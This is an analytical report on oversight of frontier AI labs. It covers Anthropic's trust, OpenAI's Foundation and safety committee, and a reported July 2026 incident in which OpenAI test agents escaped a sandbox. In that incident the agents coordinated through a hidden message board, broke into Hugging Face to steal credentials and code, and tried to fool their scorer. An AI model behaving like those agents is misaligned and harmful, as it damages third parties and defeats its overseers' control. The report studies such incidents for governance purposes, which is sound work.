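# Proposed checks on frontier AI labs: trusts, pre-release testing, legislatures and courts, and mutual limits between governments and labs

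## What a check on an AI lab is and what makes one work

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their leaders decide what the most capable systems learn to do, where those systems run and when the public can use them. A check is an arrangement that lets someone other than the decision-maker learn of a decision and change or stop it. Governments, researchers and labs have proposed or built many checks, such as trustees who elect directors, government tests before release, outside auditors, statutes, lawsuits, and limits that a lab and a government accept together. Some of these could halt a dangerous project, while others could only raise objections.

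### From training to release

A model begins with pretraining, in which the lab trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data until the network predicts such data well. Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Many of these tasks now include tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a model that works through a task with tools is called an agent. Staff then test the model, often in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no open route to the outside. The lab may start using the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, well before any customer sees it. Release is the last stage, but labs keep some models unreleased and use them only for experiments or to help train other models.

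Different people make the decisions along this path, and nearly all of them are company employees. At OpenAI, researchers launch the training runs and tests, and on-call staff judge the alarms. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident described below, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses frontier models and their safeguards. The group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. At the top, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practice. At Anthropic, the top layer is a board, and a body of trustees with no financial stake elects the majority of its members.

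Public debate tends to focus on the decision to release a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, an essay on who controls AI companies, call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. He wants the law to regulate the firm instead of the model, partly because labs update their models almost weekly and partly because a rule on the firm also covers models that labs never release, such as the one that caused the July 2026 incident.

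### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. Many of the 898 tasks may have no solution; OpenAI later counted 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Starting on 8 July they got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

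The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sent two people to OpenAI's offices along with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that also published the report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, had discovered a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

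Signs had been appearing for two months. On 8 May an agent in a training run, unable to complete a task, tried to reach the internet through a shared software service and failed. By 26 May agents had succeeded by the same route, and around then an internal team saw both the forbidden traffic and some of the activity on the improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. After discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it, responders took it offline and closed the holes they had found. When cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, and agents reached the internet again the next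 day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face caught the intrusion first, largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI over agents attacking its internal systems, which was separate misbehaviour that had not contributed to the break-in. Investigators following up the alarm found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI disclosed it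 publicly on 21 July. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems that weekend, Hugging Face might have kept searching for its attacker for some time.

Everyone who could have halted the tests worked at OpenAI, and it is hard to tell which of them had final authority. In its plan of action, the company promises to clarify who may pause or terminate activity of this kind and who may approve a restart, which suggests that staff had no clear answer in June. Stopping was also slow. Responders began ending the active test runs on 19 July. They reported the wider family of research models shut down by 23 July, ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and found one more live version from the same family on 29 July.

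OpenAI's inside account and METR's outside account disagree about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as a search for the test answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A lab that accepted OpenAI's explanation might secure its answer keys without addressing the agents' attempts to fool the scorer.

### Why competition and lawsuits may come too late

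A company that sells a bad product loses customers, and one that injures people can end up in court. In most industries, these risks provide much of the check on companies. Here, customers could not have punished OpenAI in advance over a model it was not selling.

Competition also discourages labs from slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each lab can slow its own work but not the others', so a lab that pauses alone risks its place at the frontier while the world gets no safer. They also describe financial pressure, citing an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. They think the market could help, because a hospital or bank has to defend the decisions it makes with AI and so might favour the lab that can show who checked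 its system. But they concede that this works only if buyers ask for that evidence, and that otherwise the first lab to pay for good governance gets nothing back.

Lawsuits have a different problem, which is that a claimant needs to know who did the damage, and Hugging Face did not know for five days. Even then, liability was unclear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive as confident that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and said the case was likely to raise questions about liability. Defenders of liability can fairly answer that the threat of a suit works in advance, since a firm that expects to pay for harm will spend money to avoid it. But that depends on the firm being able to pay. A court can order compensation for a stolen database, but it can do much less about a loss that is irreversible or too large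 for any company to cover. Ball does not dismiss liability, but he counts it among the tools that fall short during the transition to advanced AI. The damage to Hugging Face was small enough to repair, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that there is "no guarantee the next incident ends the same way".

### Five conditions for a working check

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it, and the authority to stop it, which people often confuse. They argue that labs currently build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators examine the systems and give warnings, but no mechanism links those warnings to a decision to stop. They derive four requirements for human control (authority, information, independence and accountability) and add time as a limit on all four. They argue mostly by analogy with banks, aircraft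 and referees, and acknowledge that the theory behind their essay does not prove their measures would work. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

This report's own list builds on theirs. A check needs information, the authority to stop an action, independence, the ability to judge in time, and protection against being removed or bypassed. The list replaces accountability, which mostly concerns what happens after a decision, with this last condition because a lab can defeat an otherwise sound check by ending it or going around it.

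Information means that the checker sees the evidence itself, early enough to act on it. METR had good access by the standards of the field. OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 unedited records of agents' actions and reasoning, invited them back twice and let them question nine researchers. But they could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR did not test that claim.

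Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, as distinct from the power to advise or publish. METR had no such power, and it arrived after the fact. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no lab that had described who outside the company can stop anything. They also insist that a power nobody has used or tested is only a claim. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them for years, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Stop authority also depends on technical preparation, because the right to order a shutdown does little if engineers need ten days to find every copy of the model.

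A checker's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it and who can dismiss it. When astronauts' lives depend on software, NASA requires the reviewers to have their own technical team, managers and budget. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also strike non-public information from the report. METR says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with labs and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with no such ties would be more independent but would probably know less, because the people who can interpret this evidence have often worked for a lab or soon will.

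Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI's staff had full access and still took from May to July to understand what they had seen. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days. METR's team spent six days on site and could not read the material by hand, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It said it could not rule out that those agents had misled it. METR estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. That is too slow to interrupt an attack, so the trigger for pausing a running system has to be agreed beforehand. OpenAI has since adopted one. If staff who receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Training and release allow more time for review. Rosenbacke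 and colleagues propose that each lab publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, with a rule fixed in advance about which reviews must finish before the next step begins.

A lab can get rid of a check without openly abolishing it. It can let the contract lapse, write the triggers so that nothing sets them off, add exceptions, reorganise the company or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their first steps, publication and then a contract, will not bind an unwilling lab, and that lasting oversight will need a statute. A lab can also bypass a check without bad faith. A rule requiring outside review before public release would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

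### Why the government is an awkward checker

A government seems best placed to meet these conditions. Only a government can force a check on a lab that refuses one, and a company cannot dismiss its regulator the way it can end a contract. A government can therefore hold stop authority that is hard to remove within its own borders. In July, public bodies became involved only late. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and members of Congress demanded action as more details came out, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

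Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he also thinks a single central one would be a poor choice politically. Keeping a regulator independent is a bigger problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate these companies while depending on them for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue. An agency that wants a model for military work has a reason to rush the review or exempt its own projects. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that defence and intelligence systems are the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to cause irreversible harm.

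A government can also misuse the technology itself, for instance to watch or silence its opponents. It could then punish a lab that refused to help by blocking its releases. So whoever gives the state the power to block releases also has to decide who can limit the state, and a legislature, a court and a lab with a legal right to refuse would each do so differently.

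## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to build an internal check that gives no government power over its releases. Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders, has had the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors. By 2026 it could elect a majority of the board, at least on paper. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they lose no money if a product is delayed. But before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven founders new voting power. Both sets of rights affect one board seat, and whether the trust could force out a chief executive depends largely on that seat.

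### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Shareholders of an ordinary American company elect its directors and can remove or sue them. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that these arrangements push a board towards shareholders' financial interests, while much of the harm from AI could fall on people who own no stock in the company and have no contract with it. Economists call such harms externalities, and a factory's pollution is the usual example. Anthropic's examples for AI ranged from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity".

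Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, in this case developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken the forum into account.

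Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider the public, but that permission gives them little reason to do so. Shareholders still choose the directors, and the public cannot vote them out for ignoring the company's stated purpose. Anthropic responded by creating a new kind of shareholder whose only job is to protect that purpose.

### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, but Delaware law also permits purpose trusts, which pursue an aim instead. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain that Anthropic's trust has the same aim as the company, so the trustees have to care about profit as well as the public. The three lawyers helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is well informed but hardly neutral. They describe five voting trustees and an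 administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

The trustees' main tool is a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic created it in 2023 at the close of a funding round, and only the trust can hold it. Class T now consists of a single share, which the trustees vote as a unit to elect and remove certain directors. The share pays them nothing, and they cannot sell it.

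Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. Under the 2023 terms, trustees serve for one year at a time, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the company gets no vote.

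Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five still there. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, followed in July, as Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, came next, on 21 October. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a report in Fortune, described him as filling one of two vacancies. It named Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine as the other trustees, with no mention of Cuéllar. (Fontaine runs the think tank CNAS.)

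That left four trustees a month before the company went public. They jointly vote a single share, so a two-two tie could leave the trust unable to use it.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. Under the 2023 plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would elect a majority within four years even if the company missed those targets. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few overseers, and that a slow start would let it fix mistakes in an untested design. The trust appointed the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now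 made up a majority. The business ethics professor Kingston wrote online that the trust had "kinda" elected a majority as promised.

### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can only choose directors, who can then dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's share prospectus. Neither the company's nor its lawyers' account of the 2023 terms gives the trustees a veto over releases. Anthropic wrote at the time that it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of daily business and ordinary commercial strategy.

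Besides the votes, the trustees have a right to certain information. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

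To stop Anthropic from releasing a model they consider dangerous, the trustees would have to learn of the release in time, agree among themselves and take their objection to the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace some of them, but they could not order the new directors to vote against the release, because directors have to use their own judgment about the company's interests. This process could take weeks, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

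Anthropic never claimed that the trust could respond to emergencies. Its example of the trust's work was giving the company's leaders a reason to examine future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from foreign governments, instead of trying to be first to market. The trust could plausibly influence such decisions, which take months or years, by choosing directors. It has some power over the people with stop authority, but no such authority itself.

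### The founders' share

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering.

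Press accounts of the prospectus describe five classes of stock. The public bought Class A, with one vote per share. Class N, mainly for business partners, has no general voting rights, and Class E gives employees votes on a few matters. The trust holds the Class T share. The important addition is Class F, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director outside the trust's group. Founder LLC holds it for the seven founders, who each have one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide. The founders also own ordinary shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at 1.6% of the total vote per founder after the offering. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%.

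Anthropic explains the arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders would have no voice in running the company. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long opposed giving founders more votes than their financial stake justifies. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told the Indian newspaper DT Next that the council would "wait and see" how this structure works, but that in the end "the founders are accountable to themselves".

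The council wants managers to answer to shareholders. The trust addresses a different worry, since shareholders might well be the people demanding a quick release. The founders' share may protect safety decisions from investors. Even if Amazon, Google and every pension fund that owns stock voted against the founders on a general matter, the founders would still win. But the share also protects the managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

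The founders' share expires once most of them have gone, and the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run the company until then and the trust will run it afterwards. He expects the changeover to come well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will be strongest only after the decisions it was designed for have been made.

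### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

The board now has seven seats. According to La Nación's account of the prospectus, the trust elects three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes, so they can choose all three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will reportedly control. Some reports, including The Tech Portal's, say that the trust elects four of the seven. The prospectus says the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove those four, which is consistent with a restriction on the seventh seat.

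This is a loss for the trust, because the 2023 plan would have given it a majority, three of five seats, without anyone's consent. It now has three of seven seats on those terms.

The trust's own power helped make this possible. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's rights, and that it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is one of the founders and the chief executive's sister. The exemption treats the trust as controlling the board, yet it lets a founder help decide whether the trust gets its majority.

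Suppose the three directors elected by the trust want to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the three elected by the other shareholders want to keep him. Assume each director has one vote and a motion needs a majority of the directors present, which is Delaware's default rule.

| Seventh seat | Votes to replace him | Votes to keep him | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director agrees with the trust's three | 4 | 3 | The board replaces him |
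| Director agrees with the other three | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Vacant | 3 | 3 | The motion fails and he stays |

A tie defeats the motion, so an empty seat favours whoever already has the job. The founders only need to keep a hostile director out of the seventh seat, and their committee could do that by rejecting every name the trust proposes, unless the company's charter sets a deadline or a way to bypass the committee. A vacancy in one of the trust's own three seats would leave its side outnumbered three to two, although the trust should be able to fill that seat by itself.

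The example also assumes that the trust's directors agree with one another, and they may not. The trust can remove any of its three directors, but it needs the committee's consent to remove the seventh, so a seventh director who starts siding with management is fairly safe from removal. One who turns against management may be fairly safe too, since the founders have no reported power to start a removal.

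The founders could also fall out. Dario Amodei has only one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. If four founders lost confidence in him, they could use the Class F share to elect new directors, who could then vote with the trust's three directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this shared control with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk. But it also describes the seven as a close-knit group that has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, so the trustees should not count on a split.

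Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. He is right about most board business, where the trust's three directors will have as much influence as before. But the change in who runs the company looks bigger than he suggests, because the founders can now block a majority that the 2023 plan would have given the trust outright. Gadinis makes a similar point in La Nación, saying that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

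### Who can change the trust or enforce it

The trust's durability depends on the rules for amending it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change under the 2023 terms. The trustees and stockholders can agree to it. The trustees and directors can also agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required increases as the trust gains power.

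Anthropic calls the stockholder override a "failsafe" and defends it by saying that the trust is an experiment. If the trustees proved incompetent or used their power for their own purposes, someone would have to be able to correct them. The company's investors had their own reasons to want a safeguard. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and then took him back, Anthropic's general counsel assured anxious investors and clients that nothing similar could happen at Anthropic.

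*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues from the same clause that if enough stockholders can rewrite the trust whenever they dislike its decisions, the trustees have power only as long as the stockholders tolerate them. The essay also discusses enforcement. According to the lawyers, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. These rules seem designed mainly to restrain the trustees, and they give the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, no role in enforcement.

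How worrying the override is depends on the size of the supermajority and on the stake and holding period needed to enforce the agreement. Anthropic and its lawyers gave none of these figures in their 2023 descriptions. It is also unclear whether the override survived the new share structure in its old form. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which suggests that some version of the override survived.

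How easily the founders could override the trust depends on the threshold. As a rough calculation, assume that an override went by general voting power, of which the founders hold 61%. They would need about one in seven of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about three in five to reach 85%. Whatever the threshold, outside investors could not reach it without the founders. In 2024 TIME was concerned that Amazon, Google and other big investors might put too much pressure on Anthropic's structure. On this calculation, the listing has removed much of that danger, and the founders are now the people most able to override the trust.

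### Safety promises and the board's committee

A trust that oversees a company's purpose needs a standard to judge the company by. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic wrote this policy and can change it, and in 2026 it removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

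The 2023 accounts of the trustees' powers include no veto over a change like this. The trustees could advise against it, or later replace directors who had supported it. Removing the pledge also makes their job harder. While it was in force, they could simply ask whether the safeguards were adequate and, if not, whether Anthropic had paused. Now they have to decide for themselves when a pause is necessary and then persuade directors who may disagree.

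On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the message. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Thezvi, who had already read the prospectus, thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and will not slow the general pace of AI development unless the whole industry does. These positions are compatible, since a lab can take care over each model while still racing its rivals. But Amodei gave no test for his promise, so a trustee would find it hard to tell whether he had broken it.

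The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to KSL, are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Making two directors responsible for the subject probably helps ensure that someone reads the safety reports. But two directors cannot outvote the rest of a seven-member board. Unless the board has given the committee power to halt a release by itself, it can only recommend a halt.

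Directors, unlike trustees, can have a financial stake in the company. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up, from which he would not profit personally, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. None of this is unusual for a listed company, but it means that the trust's financial independence does not extend to the board. The directors who would have to vote for an expensive delay may well have a stake in the share price.

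Investors seem to have paid little attention to Anthropic's governance before the listing. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that fund managers kept calling him about the company's business strategy but rarely asked about its governance. He thought Anthropic would put safety ahead of making money, and that this might deter some investors. Gadinis is more hopeful about the effects of going public. He expects investors to ask many questions, and he thinks the pressure to answer them could be as powerful as the mechanisms in the company's charter.

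### What the trust would need

The trust mainly needs a way to fill the seventh seat when the founders object. Anthropic could give the nominating committee a fixed period to reject a candidate, with written reasons, and then let the trust's second choice take the seat automatically. The founders could then no longer block the trust's majority by doing nothing. The stockholder override was meant to protect against a trust that goes badly wrong, which the founders could fairly worry about. If the override still exists, the committee's consent gives them a second and much easier safeguard against the same danger.

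The trustees also need to learn of dangerous plans while there is still time to talk to the directors. Their right to advance notice could cover large training runs, major releases and the first internal deployment of a new model, with a waiting period after each notice. Anthropic would object to the delay, and for routine updates the objection would be reasonable, so the rule would have to apply only to models well beyond anything the company had already tested.

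Notice is of little use to the trustees if they cannot judge what they are told. Thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership in October supports this view. It had experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, but Christiano, the safety researcher among the first trustees, had left. The trustees could appoint another safety researcher to the empty fifth seat. They could also ask for a technical staff, and may be able to get one without changing the trust agreement, because the 2023 terms let them request resources as well as information.

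Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering brought in roughly $79 billion more. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. A delay would probably lower its share price, however, which would reduce the wealth of the founders and staff.

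Outsiders need evidence that the trustees are willing to disagree with management. If the trustees give their advice in private, outsiders can't tell whether they approved of a decision, lost an argument about it or never heard of it. Anthropic could publish the current override threshold and, after a suitable delay, a list of the times its leaders rejected the trustees' advice on safety. If the trustees ever removed a director over such a disagreement, the public would learn a good deal about whether the arrangement works.

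## OpenAI's controlling foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, plays the role at OpenAI that a trust plays at Anthropic. It appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that trains and sells the models. A small safety committee of the Foundation's board can also halt a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. But nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, and outsiders know little about what the committee sees or decides.

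### One charity, two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and in 2024 it proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's as roughly 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

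The Foundation controls OpenAI's board through a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint directors. Its 26% stake would not give it control by itself. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. They belong to a coalition that wants regulators to pause OpenAI's planned stock-market listing or set conditions on it.

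Shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss directors but cannot choose their replacements. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a dismissal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes and that shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. With the stakes held in October 2025, investors would have needed about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation to dismiss a director without its support.

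The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". But if a company director put sales ahead of safety, the people deciding whether to remove that director would mostly be fellow members of the company's board. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

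### From a safety finding to a halted release

OpenAI's staff make the initial safety findings. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge. These staff test models against the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that the rules require adequate safeguards before a model with a "High" capability is deployed and before one with a "Critical" capability is developed further.

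OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds and whether its safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders then brief the Safety and Security Committee on the evaluations for major releases, as Peters reported in The Verge in 2024. The committee can ask for more data, request a delay until the company fixes a problem, or halt the release. It can do so even when the framework would allow the release, which matters because the company writes the framework.

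The committee may also need to act where the framework gives little guidance. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had nonetheless classed one model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for its hacking ability. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, but until it did, the committee had no detailed public standard for judging such a model.

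The committee's information comes mainly from the managers it oversees. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, without a vote, and receives the same safety information as the directors. These rights help if managers want to keep something from Kolter alone, but not if the directors know as little as OpenAI's incident-response leaders did before the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

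It is also unclear whether the committee can stop anything besides a release. Its published powers let it oversee "model development and deployment" and require "mitigation measures", but the only thing they explicitly allow it to halt is a release. That power would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the company's safety actions, which could include training runs and internal deployment. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

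Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, originally served with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

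A board normally appoints its own committees, so the Foundation's directors can presumably replace these members. OpenAI has promised to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but has made no similar promise about its membership. Directors who disliked the committee's decisions could therefore leave its powers unchanged and replace its members with people more likely to agree with them.

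### What the two states obtained

California recorded OpenAI's promises in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware recorded similar promises in a statement agreeing not to object, which its Department of Justice summarised in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both documents protect Kolter's observer rights and the committee's power to halt releases. They also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues.

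This rule is stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. A director could not defend releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the sales that OpenAI would lose by waiting. The rule also covers the Foundation's finances, because the Foundation is a stockholder. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that this would encourage the Foundation to favour speed. The rule forbids directors from weighing the warrant, but it is hard to tell whether they do.

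The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the phrase. Holding back a model that can help make weapons clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain regretted that the states had not explicitly extended the rule to such lobbying.

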